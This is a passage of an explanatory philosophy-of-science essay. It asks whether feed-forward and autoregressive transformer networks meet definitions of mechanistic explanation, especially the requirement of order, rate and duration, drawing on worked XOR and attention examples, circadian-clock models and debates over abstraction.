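# Whether feed-forward and autoregressive neural networks meet the criteria for mechanistic explanation

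## What mechanistic explanation requires and how these networks compute

A mechanistic explanation describes the parts of a system, what they do, and how their arrangement in space and time produces a phenomenon. Much of biology relies on such explanations. Philosophers of science began studying them in earnest around the turn of the century, partly because the life sciences did not fit well with the older view that explaining an event means deriving it from a law of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) recounts that the older view also had trouble distinguishing explanations from predictions. For example, a barometer reading can be used to predict a storm but does not explain it.

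An artificial neural network is a large set of simple numerical units, usually arranged in layers, that turns an input such as a photograph or text into an output. Researchers who study these networks now talk freely about their "mechanisms". Whether the word applies depends on what a mechanism must have, and one of the most influential philosophical definitions includes a requirement about time that the mathematics of a neural network does not obviously meet.

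### A synapse and a definition

A small gap separates a nerve cell from the cell it signals to. When an electrical signal reaches the end of the first cell, that cell releases neurotransmitter molecules into the gap. The molecules diffuse across and bind to receptors on the second cell. This depolarises the second cell, meaning that the voltage across its membrane shifts in the positive direction.

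This is the leading example in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes from start ...".

*Entities* are the things in the mechanism, such as the neurotransmitter, the receptor and the membrane. *Activities* are what the things do, and scientists usually name them with verbs, such as release, diffuse and bind. Machamer and colleagues insist on both because, on their view, a record of which entities were in which state at which moment would leave out what produces the changes. For example, pneumonia clears up because of something penicillin does, not just because penicillin is there. Entities and activities also constrain each other. A transmitter can bind to a receptor, for instance, only because both have suitable structures and charges.

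*Organisation* is the arrangement of the entities and activities. The entities often need the right location, structure and orientation, and the activities "must have a temporal order, rate, and duration". The temporal requirement is the troublesome one for neural networks, and the paper develops it less than one might hope. The example that follows it is spatial (two neurons must lie close together for the transmitter to diffuse from one to the other). Some pages later, the paper lists rate and duration among the features by which scientists may tell one activity from another, but it sets no standard for how exactly a description must state them.

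*Regular* means that the mechanism works in the same way, always or for the most part, under the same conditions. The *set-up* and *termination conditions* are the points at which a description begins and ends, and the paper explains them with a close-up of one stage of the synapse story, the channel that lets sodium into the first cell. At rest the inside of a neuron sits at roughly −70 millivolts relative to the outside. The channel is a protein with a corkscrew-shaped segment that carries evenly spaced positive charges. Then:

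1. A spreading depolarisation repels those charges.
2. The corkscrew rotates and opens a pore through the membrane.
3. The protein bends, and hairpin-shaped loops move into the pore, where their charges make it selective for sodium.
4. Sodium ions flow into the cell, and the voltage climbs, peaking at about +50 millivolts.

The set-up here includes the protein's shape and charges, the difference in sodium concentration across the membrane, temperature and acidity. Most of these are standing features of the mechanism that determine what can happen next, rather than inputs, so Machamer and colleagues avoid the words "input" and "output". The termination condition is the raised sodium level and voltage inside the cell, which biologists treat as an endpoint because they regard the depolarisation as a single process. The division into four numbered steps is also a convenience, since the real process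 is continuous. The description includes the order of the steps and the voltages, but no times in milliseconds.

The last requirement is *productive continuity*, which means that a full description leaves no gaps between stages. If we draw a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity by which one stage brings about the next. If nobody can say what that activity is, the description has a gap and is only a mechanism sketch. The paper's historical example is a diagram of protein synthesis that the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew in 1953. It showed where the energy came from and where in the cell the protein formed, but it had no step that could put the amino acids in the right sequence. That sequence is central to a protein, and its origin remained unexplained until biologists found messenger RNA and transfer RNA and saw that hydrogen bonding between them ordered the amino acids.

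Machamer and colleagues limited their analysis to molecular biology and neurobiology, and did not claim that every explanation describes a mechanism. They suspected that the analysis would apply to other sciences, "maybe even to cognitive or social mechanisms", but left the question open. Judging a neural network by their 2000 definition therefore extends the definition beyond the cases it came from. Later philosophers have offered looser definitions meant for more general use.

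### Etiological and constitutive explanation

We can explain why a balloon expanded by saying that somebody heated it, or by saying that the molecules inside began to move faster and hit its wall with greater force. In 1984, the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished these as *etiological* explanation, which cites earlier causes, and *constitutive* explanation, which describes what goes on inside the thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the balloon example and contrasts these explanations with the gas law. The law correctly relates temperature to volume, but it provides no constitutive explanation because it only describes how balloons always behave.

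The entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the same distinction with memory. An etiological explanation of how children develop the capacity to recall episodes from their lives will mention brain development and interactions with parents. To explain constitutively how people encode such episodes, one has to name the working parts and say what they do.

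Both questions also apply to neural networks. A network came to recognise cats through training, in which a procedure adjusted its numerical settings over many examples until its errors were small. Explaining how it recognises the cat in a particular photograph requires describing what its layers do between receiving the photograph and classifying it. Training clearly takes place over time, so the timing requirement poses little difficulty for the first explanation. The difficulty lies with the constitutive question, which is about how the trained network operates.

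### A feed-forward network with two inputs

A feed-forward network has no feedback connections. According to *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, information flows from the input through intermediate computations to the output. Mathematically, the network is a chain of functions, each of which is a layer, so a three-layer network computes f(x) = f3(f2(f1(x))). A network that also feeds its outputs back into itself is called recurrent.

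Each layer consists of units that work in parallel. A unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a number (a *weight*), adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The textbook's first worked example is a network that computes "exclusive or". It receives two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and should return 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of the inputs can do this. When x1 is 0 the answer has to rise as x2 rises, and when x1 is 1 it has to fall, but a weighted sum gives x2 one fixed weight. The best that such a model can manage is to answer 0.5 every time. Two intermediate, or *hidden*, units solve the problem:

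h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

Kang, in *L2 deep feedforward networks*, a set of lecture slides, carries the arithmetic through for all four possible inputs:

| x1, x2 | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | h1 | h2 | y = h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first hidden unit counts how many inputs are on. The second is zero unless both are on, in which case the output subtracts twice its value, cancelling the count. One can therefore say what each part contributes. The arrangement also matters, because exchanging the two weights in the last line, so that y = −2·h1 + h2, changes the output for the input (1, 0) from 1 to −2. Philosophers of mechanism use this kind of dependence on arrangement to distinguish mechanisms, such as a clock that stops telling the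 time if its parts are shuffled, from mere heaps, such as a sandpile whose weight does not depend on how its grains are arranged.

The textbook's weights were chosen by hand. Training would usually produce less tidy ones, and a practical network can have billions of them, but the operations are the same kind.

### Transformers and the production of text

Most language models are transformers, a type of network dating from 2017. *Transformers*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), explains how they work. These models take in and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. Each token then has its own column of computation, which passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. Each block has two main steps. *Attention* brings information into each column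 from other columns, and then the block processes each column separately.

Attention exists because words depend on other words. Take a sentence that has got as far as "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The word "it" may turn out to mean the chicken (too tired) or the road (too wide), so the vector for "it" ought to draw on the vectors for both. In simplified form the calculation compares the current token's vector with its own and every earlier one, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted sum:

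a_i = Σ α_ij · x_j, summed over all j ≤ i

where the weights α_ij come from the dot products x_i · x_j. Suppose three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and we want the result for the third. Its dot products with the three are 1, 1 and 2. A standard function called softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, turns these into weights of about 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. The weighted sum is then roughly (0.79, 0.79).

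In a real attention layer, three learned matrices give each token a *query*, which represents the information relevant to it, a *key*, which is compared with other tokens' queries, and a *value*, which holds the information it passes on. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel with different matrices. The original transformer had eight heads in each layer and used vectors of 512 numbers. In models that write from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens.

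A small feed-forward network does the second job, applying the formula ReLU(xW1 + b1)W2 + b2 to each column separately. The exclusive-or network has the same form, and with two hidden units and the right matrices and constants, the formula yields exactly the table above. The original transformer used 2,048 hidden units per block.

Both jobs add their results to the column's vector instead of overwriting it, and the running total is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing. Layers read from it and write to it, and attention heads carry information from one token's stream to another's. Whatever a layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it, and the paper reports hints that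 some units do remove information. This is at least a promising vocabulary for anyone looking for parts and activities, because it describes components by what they do with information, which is to read, write, move and delete it.

After the final layer, the network converts the last column's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *LLM LE2 VT2026 Basics*, a university lecture (Heintz, 2026), gives the example "and thanks for all the", after which "fish" gets a probability of 0.70, "memories" 0.10 and "support" 0.05, and other words share the rest. A *forward pass* is one complete computation from the input to this list of probabilities, and it produces no text.

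A program generates text by running the network in a loop. It picks a token according to the probabilities, say "fish", appends it to the input and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until it reaches a stopping point. In its basic form, this *autoregressive* generation takes two hundred forward passes to produce a reply of two hundred tokens, though practical systems save intermediate results from earlier passes in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Within a single pass, information travels only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. Between passes, the token chosen from the top layer's output returns to the bottom layer as part of the next input.

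That description still fits the systems in use, with some qualifications. In November 2025 the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka wrote in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that the largest and most capable models with public weights were still autoregressive transformers, though alternatives such as text diffusion models had appeared. A year later, Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* included several models that send each token through some layers more than once. GLM-5.4 has 78 distinct layers but runs layers 27 to 54 twice, for a total of 106 layer applications, and Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle twelve layers three times. These two models repeat layers a fixed number of times, so one can still write the whole pass as a single longer chain in which some links share their weights. But the label "feed-forward" fits such models less well than it fits the two-input network.

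### What the equations leave out

In the three equations that define the exclusive-or network, y depends on h1 and h2, and each of these depends on x1 and x2. This puts the computation in a partial order, because y can't be computed without both hidden values. But the equations don't specify how long any step takes or whether h1 is computed before h2. They hold equally for a student who works through them in a minute with a pencil and for a chip that finishes in a fraction of a second. The same is true of a transformer's equations, though they are much longer.

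A critic can therefore use the 2000 definition to argue that such a network has at most one of the three temporal features, and that one only in a thin sense. A harsher critic could argue that the network is not a mechanism at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes relations of mathematical necessity from mechanisms because they hold in every possible world and do not depend on the causal structure of this one. The equation 2 − 2·1 = 0 is such a relation. If the network is just its equations, it has no speed, because nothing happens in it. A computer carrying out the equations does take time, but if the network is that computer, it is still unclear whether the durations belong to the network or only to the hardware.

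Most philosophers who apply mechanistic ideas to neural networks have done so without settling this. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the 2000 scheme almost item by item to a network that classifies images. The set-up conditions include the initialised parameters; then an image enters, the intermediate activities filter it and condense the results layer by layer, and the process terminates in a probability for each class. Rabiza repeats the point that rate and duration characterise activities, but assigns neither to any step when describing the image network. The steps form a sequence, as they did for the sodium channel. The difference is that everyone assumes a sodium channel opens at a definite speed, which a physiologist could measure.

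Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, raise a different worry about the equations. A whole language model could in principle be written as a single enormous composite function, but the function would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. Like the gas law, it would only redescribe the behaviour, though at great length. On their view, an explanation has to pick out the components that matter and show how they produce the behaviour by intervening on them, changing one part and seeing what else changes. They cite the 2000 paper when they summarise what a mechanism is, but they mention only organised entities and activities and leave out the clause on rate and duration. The omission may be a harmless abbreviation, or it may be a sign that the clause never mattered much, at least outside biology.

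The discussion so far concerns the network itself. Whether the network also describes the mechanism of a brain is a separate question, though the word "neural" makes the two easy to confuse. *Deep Feedforward Networks* states that the field borrowed loosely from neuroscience, and that feed-forward networks are best regarded as machines for approximating functions "rather than as models of brain function". Some neuroscientists and psychologists do use them as models of the brain, and then they must also meet the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M. The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed in 2011 that the variables in an explanatory model should correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the real mechanism, and that the dependencies among the variables should correspond to causal relations among its parts.

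An example from Machamer and colleagues separates the two questions. A biologist writes a program that represents how the order of bases in DNA determines the order of amino acids in a protein. As a representation, the program can be accurate or inaccurate about cells. When it runs on a computer, it is also "an actual mechanism of a very different kind". It would still be a mechanism if its biology were wrong, and its biology could be right even if nobody ever ran it. The time the program takes to run is a fact about the computer and doesn't represent anything about cells, unless the biologist meant the program's steps to keep pace with the steps in the cell.

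## How strictly philosophers of mechanism require order, rate and duration

Readers can interpret the requirement of order, rate and duration permissively or strictly. On the permissive reading, Machamer and colleagues were describing what physical activities are like. A molecule binds to a receptor before or after other events, at some speed and for some length of time, whether or not anyone has measured these. Any physical activity therefore meets the requirement, which excludes little except things that do not happen in time.

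On the demanding reading, anyone explaining a phenomenon must state the order, rate and duration of the activities wherever a change in these would change the phenomenon. For example, a biologist can leave out how long a signal takes to cross a synapse when explaining how it crosses, but not when explaining why the second cell responds slightly later than the first, because the delay is then the phenomenon being explained.

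A computer running a neural network passes the permissive test as easily as a molecule does. We would have to find out which facts about timing, if any, affect what the network does before we could apply the demanding test.

### What the 2000 text supports

The grammar favours the permissive reading, since the sentence is about activities, not descriptions of them. Most of the paper's examples favour it too. Machamer and colleagues discuss *mechanism schemas*, abstract descriptions that a scientist can fill in with known parts and activities. Their example is James Watson's diagram of how cells make proteins, roughly DNA → RNA → protein. For some RNA viruses the schema is just RNA → protein, and for retroviruses it is RNA → DNA → RNA → protein. These schemas differ in which steps they contain and in what order, but none includes a rate. Machamer and colleagues nevertheless hold that a schema,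 once filled in, explains the phenomenon and can also yield predictions, such as the sequence of amino acids in a protein.

"Thinking about Mechanisms" also requires productive continuity, which suggests that a mechanistic description need not specify rates. The paper says that a description with a missing activity is only a sketch, but it never says the same of a missing rate.

The best evidence that a mechanistic explanation must specify rate and duration is the remark in "Thinking about Mechanisms" that scientists may individuate activities by them. The paper also lists location and the types of entity involved, followed by more specific criteria such as direction, the energy needed to form a bond and the range over which a force acts. If rate helps define an activity, a description that omits it may fail to identify the activity. For example, sodium ions leak slowly into a resting neuron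 and rush into it when the channels open. Both are movements of the same ions in the same direction, so a biologist who left out the difference in speed would miss much of what distinguishes them. But the paper says only that activities "may be" individuated in this way, which does not make it a requirement.

Two smaller details in the paper also hint at rates. The textbook diagram of the synapse that it reproduces separates long-term steps, such as making and storing the transmitter, from the more rapid steps of immediate signalling, though without numbers. The set-up conditions for the sodium channel include temperature, which affects most biological processes partly by changing their speed.

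On balance, the permissive reading is the better interpretation of the sentence itself. The main support for the demanding reading is the aim of showing how a phenomenon comes about, which requires describing timing if the phenomenon is itself a matter of timing.

### How the definitions compare

Other philosophers have defined mechanisms without mentioning rate or duration, including Stuart Glennan (in separate definitions from 1996 and 2002), William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen (2005), and Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson (2012). James Woodward's 2002 condition on models of mechanisms also mentions neither. Glennan and others have since promoted the "minimal mechanism", which is meant to capture what the competing definitions have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes most of these accounts side by side.

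| Definition | What makes something a mechanism | What it requires about time |
|---|---|---|
| Glennan (1996) | Parts produce a behaviour by interacting according to direct causal laws | Nothing explicit |
| Machamer and colleagues (2000) | Organised entities and activities produce regular changes | Order, rate and duration, between a start and a finish |
| Glennan (2002) | Parts interact in ways that invariant generalisations about change describe | Nothing explicit |
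| Woodward (2002) | Organised, separately changeable components behave in ways that stay invariant under intervention | Nothing explicit, but a model must show how the output varies when components change |
| Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) | A structure performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation | Nothing explicit, though "orchestrated functioning" suggests coordination |
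| Illari and Williamson (2012) | Organised entities and activities are responsible for a phenomenon | Nothing explicit |
| Minimal mechanism | Organised entities, with their activities and interactions, are responsible for a phenomenon | Nothing explicit |

In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) judges that the leading definitions differ "more in language than content". This is partly true of how they treat time. The other definitions allow rates, since a causal law or a generalisation about change can include one, but they do not require them. Woodward's condition comes closest to the demanding reading, though it does not mention time. If slowing one component changes the output, a model with no information about speed cannot show how the output depends on that component, and so it fails the condition.

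The encyclopedia explains most of the minimal definition's omissions. Glennan and others dropped regularity to include mechanisms that work only once, and function to include those that serve no end. The encyclopedia does not explain why the definition leaves out time, and it still lists order, rate and duration as the ingredients of temporal organisation. The omission therefore looks more like a way to keep the definition short than a change of mind. According to the entry, users can make the definition's terms concrete "in lax or demanding ways, depending on one's intellectual needs", so they can choose between the two readings.

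### Timing in the fruit fly's clock

A loose treatment of timing isn't enough to explain some phenomena. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Thinking Dynamically About Biological Mechanisms*, argue that philosophers have concentrated on how scientists take mechanisms apart and neglected how they put them back together. Biologists often put a mechanism back together by imagining its steps one after another, which works for simple sequences but doesn't show how a system with feedback will behave in real time. For such systems, scientists give what Bechtel and Abrahamsen call *dynamic mechanistic explanations*. They identify the parts and operations in the laboratory, then write differential equations whose variables and terms correspond to properties of those parts and operations.

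Their main example is the circadian clock, the internal rhythm of about 24 hours that persists when an organism has no cues to the time of day. In 1971 Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer reported fruit flies with mutations that shortened, lengthened or abolished the rhythm. Konopka traced all three types to one gene, *period* or *per*. In 1990 Paul Hardin, Jeffrey Hall and Michael Rosbash showed that the gene's messenger RNA and its protein, PER, both rise and fall daily, with the protein peaking about eight hours after the RNA. They proposed a loop:

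1. The cell copies the gene into RNA and uses the RNA to make PER.
2. PER moves into the nucleus and suppresses further copying of the gene.
3. The PER in the nucleus breaks down, the suppression lifts, and the cycle begins again.

Mental rehearsal can suggest that this loop will oscillate, but it cannot show whether the oscillation will last. Many systems of this kind oscillate for a while and then settle into a steady state. Even early simulations misled people. In 1965 Brian Goodwin concluded from a model of a similar loop that it would keep oscillating if two or three repressor molecules acted together. Three years later, J. S. Griffith found that sustained oscillation required more than nine, which was biologically unrealistic.

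Albert Goldbeter's model of the fly's clock, published in 1995, has five equations. The first gives the rate at which the amount of RNA, M, changes:

dM/dt = vs · KI^n / (KI^n + PN^n) − vm · M / (Km + M)

The first term is the production of RNA, which has a maximum rate of vs and slows as the concentration of PER in the nucleus, PN, rises. Production falls to half its maximum when PN equals KI, and n is the number of molecules that must cooperate to suppress the gene. If n is 4, raising PN from KI to twice KI cuts production from 50% of the maximum to about 6%. The second term is the breakdown of RNA, which has a maximum rate of vm, and Km sets how quickly breakdown approaches that maximum as RNA accumulates.

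Goldbeter's system stopped oscillating with some parameter values but produced a sustained 24-hour rhythm with others, which he argued were biologically plausible. He then varied the maximum rate at which PER breaks down before entering the nucleus. Between two critical values of this rate, the period ranged from 19.3 to 64 hours. Goldbeter suggested that such a change might explain Konopka's fast and slow mutants.

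The parts, the order of the steps and the connections between them are the same throughout. Only the rates differ, and they determine how long the cycle takes and whether there is a lasting cycle. This example is the strongest support for the demanding reading, because an explanation of the 24-hour rhythm that omitted the rates would omit what makes the difference.

However, a model can match the period of a rhythm and still have the wrong parts, as this one did. Biologists soon recognised that PER lacks the structure needed to bind to DNA and suppress its own gene directly. Over the next ten years they found other proteins that complete the loop, and a second loop.

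### Abstract patterns and the dispute about detail

The same research also suggests that scientists can explain a good deal with very little detail. In mammals the clock consists of thousands of neurons. David Welsh and colleagues separated some of these in a dish and found that they kept their own rhythms, with periods from 21.25 to 26.25 hours. When the connections are intact, the neurons share a common rhythm. In a 2009 simulation, Vasalou and colleagues connected the neurons in a "small-world" pattern, in which most connections are short and a few are long. This pattern explains why the simulated neurons synchronised much better than neurons connected only to their neighbours, and about as well as neurons that were all connected to one another.

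Levy and Bechtel (2013) defend this kind of explanation in *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms*. They argue that philosophers of mechanism have overemphasized the specifics of parts and operations. Scientists can sometimes ignore these and use graph theory, the mathematics of networks, to show how any mechanism with a certain pattern of connections will behave. They illustrate this with research on *network motifs*, small patterns of connection that recur in biological networks.

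One widely studied motif in gene regulation is the coherent feed-forward loop, which has little in common with a feed-forward neural network except the lack of feedback. Gene X switches on gene Y, and in one version gene Z switches on only when the products of both X and Y are present. A brief signal from X has no effect on Z because Y's product doesn't have time to build up. A longer signal switches Z on after a delay. A diagram of these connections can explain why there is a delay, if we assume that Y's product takes time to accumulate. To explain why the delay lasts twenty minutes rather than two, we also need to know the rate at which Y's product accumulates.

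Bechtel co-wrote both this paper and the one on the fruit fly, and the two papers are compatible. How much an explanation has to include about time depends on how much of the phenomenon is temporal and how precisely we have specified it.

Other philosophers have used abstraction to argue against mechanistic explanation. Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* describes how Mazviita Chirimuuta attributed to David Kaplan and Carl Craver the view that more detail always makes a model better. She objected by citing neuroscience models that explain why a circuit performs a computation by showing that the computation is efficient, for instance because it reduces redundancy. Many different mechanisms could carry out that computation, and Chirimuuta held that describing one of them would not improve the explanation.

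Craver and Kaplan replied in 2020 that they had never held this view. Their model-to-mechanism mapping requirement commits them only to the claim that *some* details are necessary, because a model with no information about the inside of a system merely redescribes what the system does. They hold that more detail improves an explanation only if it is relevant. Their ideal, "Salmon-completeness", is a description of all and only the parts, properties, activities and organisational features relevant to the phenomenon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver has also said that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons for leaving details out. *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016) argues that even ideally complete mechanistic explanations normally involve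 abstraction, because it helps to pick out what produces a general phenomenon.

This reply in effect adopts a mild form of the demanding reading. "Some details" need not include any details about time. Leaving out relevant rates makes an explanation less complete, but it can still be mechanistic. Hochstein objects that Craver and Kaplan still expect too much of individual models. One model may have to distort a mechanism's structure to represent its dynamics, and another may have to do the reverse, so the complete explanation may be spread over several models that no one could combine. If so, a system may have a mechanistic explanation even if one description of it omits rates.

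### Whether a definition without time is trivial

If rates are optional, critics may wonder what the definition of a mechanism rules out. According to Hochstein, everything is a mechanism if the definition is too loose, and hardly anything is if it is too strict. A liquid's flow results from interactions among its molecules, but swapping the molecules around doesn't change the flow, so it is unclear whether this counts as a mechanism. Michael Silberstein argues that philosophers who try to fit the brain's large-scale networks into their account have to broaden it so much that it no longer differs from causal explanation in general.

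Franklin-Hall illustrates the objection with bad explanations that satisfy the usual definitions. The phenomenon is a neuron's capacity to release transmitter at one end when it receives transmitter at the other. The textbook explanation describes channels opening in turn along the cell. Suppose that the membrane also vibrates slightly whenever transmitter arrives. One could write a model in which transmitter arrives, the membrane vibrates, calcium enters and the cell releases transmitter. Each step follows the one before, but the vibration has no effects. Another model divides the neuron into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next. A third describes every atom. Franklin-Hall argues that mechanists would want to reject all three but have yet to explain adequately what causation is, which parts are the right ones and how fine the description should be.

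A stricter requirement about time would not solve the problem with any of these explanations, because none of them lacks temporal information. The vibration comes before the calcium, and a physiologist could measure how long it lasts. The four chunks and the atoms all change state in a definite order and at a definite speed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry that Craver co-wrote, answers the charge of triviality with a list of things that are not mechanisms:

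- objects that are not doing anything
- correlations
- mere sequences in time, such as Wednesday following Tuesday
- mere arrangements in space, such as a jigsaw puzzle
- inferences, arguments and mathematical proofs
- symmetries in physics
- fundamental laws and fundamental causal relations
- relations of logical and mathematical necessity
- classifications, such as the periodic table

The list shows that the minimal definition excludes some things, but that time has little to do with why. Tuesday and Wednesday have a fixed order, and each lasts 24 hours. They fail to form a mechanism because Tuesday doesn't cause Wednesday. A proof has no rate or duration, but it would fail even if it had them, because its premises don't cause its conclusion. In every such case, the definition requires causation, or at least something that acts.

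The list only partly answers the critics. Few people would have mistaken the periodic table for a mechanism, and the harder cases are systems with many causes, like the liquid or the brain. Lauren Ross, whose work Hochstein discusses, thinks that biologists themselves distinguish among causal systems. They speak of a *pathway* when they want to trace what leads to what, as in a metabolic pathway, and of a *mechanism* when they want to show how each step brings about the next. A description that gives only the causal order would then be a pathway explanation. Some mechanists reply that it is still an abstract description of a mechanism. But Ross's distinction, too, depends on how much a description includes about the causes, and a biologist could add a rate to every arrow in a pathway without explaining how any step works.

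In its entry on inferences, the encyclopedia adds that people and other systems carry out inferences through mechanisms, although an inference itself is not a mechanism because it is defined by a logical relation between premise and conclusion. When a mathematician works through a written proof, for example, the activity in the mathematician's brain has an order, a rate and a duration, although the proof itself takes no time.

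## Whether the mechanism is the mathematical model or the machine that runs it

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call neural networks "mathematical objects" and identify them with deterministic functions from inputs to outputs. A function in this sense is only a pairing of each input with one output. It might pair (1, 1) with 0, for example, but that pairing doesn't happen at any time, and nothing brings it about. If a network is a function, it has no activities, so it makes no sense to ask about their order, rate or duration.

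Networks run on computers, and a running computer has working parts, such as transistors and memory cells, that are physically active. But researchers who explain how a network recognises a cat rarely mention those parts. They talk about units, layers and attention heads, which come from the mathematics. So anyone who calls a network a mechanism has to say whether they mean the mathematical model, the machine, or something the two have in common.

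### One function, several mechanisms

For inputs of 0 and 1, the exclusive-or function fits into a table of four rows. The textbook network with two hidden units computes it by counting the inputs that are on and subtracting a correction when both are. A programmer could instead store the four rows in a computer's memory and have the machine look up the answer, with no arithmetic. A different network would also do the job:

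h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

Here h1 is 1 only when the first input is on alone, and h2 is 1 only when the second is on alone. All three systems give the same four answers, but they break in different ways:

| System | Change | Outputs for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | None | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Counting network | Set h1 to 0 | 0, 0, 0, −2 |
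| Difference network | Set h1 to 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Lookup table | Erase the row for (1, 0) | 0, 1, no answer, 0 |

They also respond differently to inputs outside the table. Given (2, 0), the counting network returns 0, the difference network returns 2, and the lookup table has no matching row.

The four input-output pairs therefore don't determine the mechanism. Craver and Kaplan use the term *phenomenal model* for a description that covers only a mechanism's inputs, outputs and modulators, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts such models with constitutive explanations. Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, likewise treats the bare function as what a mechanism has to explain.

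This undermines the simplest version of the objection. A network's equations specify its intermediate quantities and what each one depends on, as well as its function, but they are still equations. "Set h1 to 0" can mean writing a new equation and working out what follows from it, or changing a number in a running computer and seeing what comes out, and only the second is an intervention on a cause.

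### Rabiza's defence

Rabiza treats the objection as one about completeness. Craver's 2007 standard requires a complete mechanistic explanation to cover every causally relevant part and operation, with no gaps or placeholders. A deep network is normally an abstract specification that leaves out whatever carries out the computation. Rabiza concedes that fully meeting the standard would require "instantiation blueprints" that supply the missing physical details.

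One of Rabiza's answers is that a network's equations amount to a mechanism sketch. The equations omit the physical structure by design, but they still constrain it, because a machine can run the network only if it has enough distinguishable states and its parts affect one another in the right pattern. Mechanical, electronic and magnetic devices could all meet these conditions. Rabiza argues that people who want to understand or improve an AI system often don't need to know which kind of device it runs on.

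That is probably right, but "sketch" is an odd word for it. Machamer and colleagues use the word for a description with a gap that nobody can yet fill, like Zamecnik's diagram of protein synthesis, whereas engineers know how their chips work. Their term "schema" fits better. But a sketch or schema has to describe something, so if the equations outline how a computer works, then the computer is the mechanism and the network is a description of it. Fuentes reports a related dilemma from Haimovici (2013), in which a computational explanation without physical detail is only a sketch, and one with physical detail no longer applies to other kinds of computers.

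Rabiza also argues that networks are *functional mechanisms*, whose parts have jobs they can do well or badly, as a heart has the job of pumping blood. A computing system's job is to manipulate variables according to rules. A deep network does this by manipulating digits, which he says are ultimately ranges of voltage. This is a good answer for a network running on a machine.

However, Rabiza extends it to computing systems that exist only in mathematics, drawing on a 2015 book by the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini. The example is a Turing machine, an idealised device that moves along a tape of squares, reading, erasing and writing symbols. Piccinini holds that even if nobody builds one, its tape and processing device are "explicitly defined as spatiotemporal components", and that their organised activities explain what the machine computes. Rabiza adds that mathematically defined computing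 systems relate to real ones roughly as geometric triangles relate to triangular objects.

This support is weak because a Turing machine's steps have a definite order but take no time until somebody builds the device or works through it by hand. The comparison with triangles also counts against the conclusion, since only a physical triangle, such as a bracket, can hold up a shelf. Fuentes, who defends a version of Piccinini's general approach, classifies a universal Turing machine with an unbounded tape as purely mathematical and accepts only versions with a limited tape as physical computing systems.

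Even if Piccinini is right about Turing machines, it isn't clear that his point applies to neural networks. The exclusive-or equations don't define a tape or moving parts, or specify where h1 is relative to h2.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes machines, which can be on or off, from mechanisms, which are how things work. When a mechanism involves a machine, it is the machine in action. By this distinction, the mechanism exists only while the computer is running the network, so neither a file of trained weights on a disk nor the idle computer that holds it is a mechanism.

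Rabiza puts the question of what networks are outside the scope of his chapter and concludes that taking them apart is a useful method whatever the answer. The evidence that the method is useful is better than the evidence about what networks are. In one of his examples, researchers at OpenAI worked out how part of an image network detects curves, then set the weights of a blank network by hand to do the same thing. The handmade detectors responded much like the originals. To build them, the researchers needed to know how the units affected one another, but not how the chip worked.

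### Computation as a kind of mechanism

A stronger defence starts from running machines. Piccinini is the main proponent of the *mechanistic account of computation*, which treats computing as something that certain physical mechanisms do. The *Review of Physical Computation* quotes a definition from his book, according to which a functional mechanism computes when it manipulates a medium-independent vehicle by following a rule. A vehicle is whatever the machine manipulates, such as a voltage. A rule links inputs and internal states to outputs.

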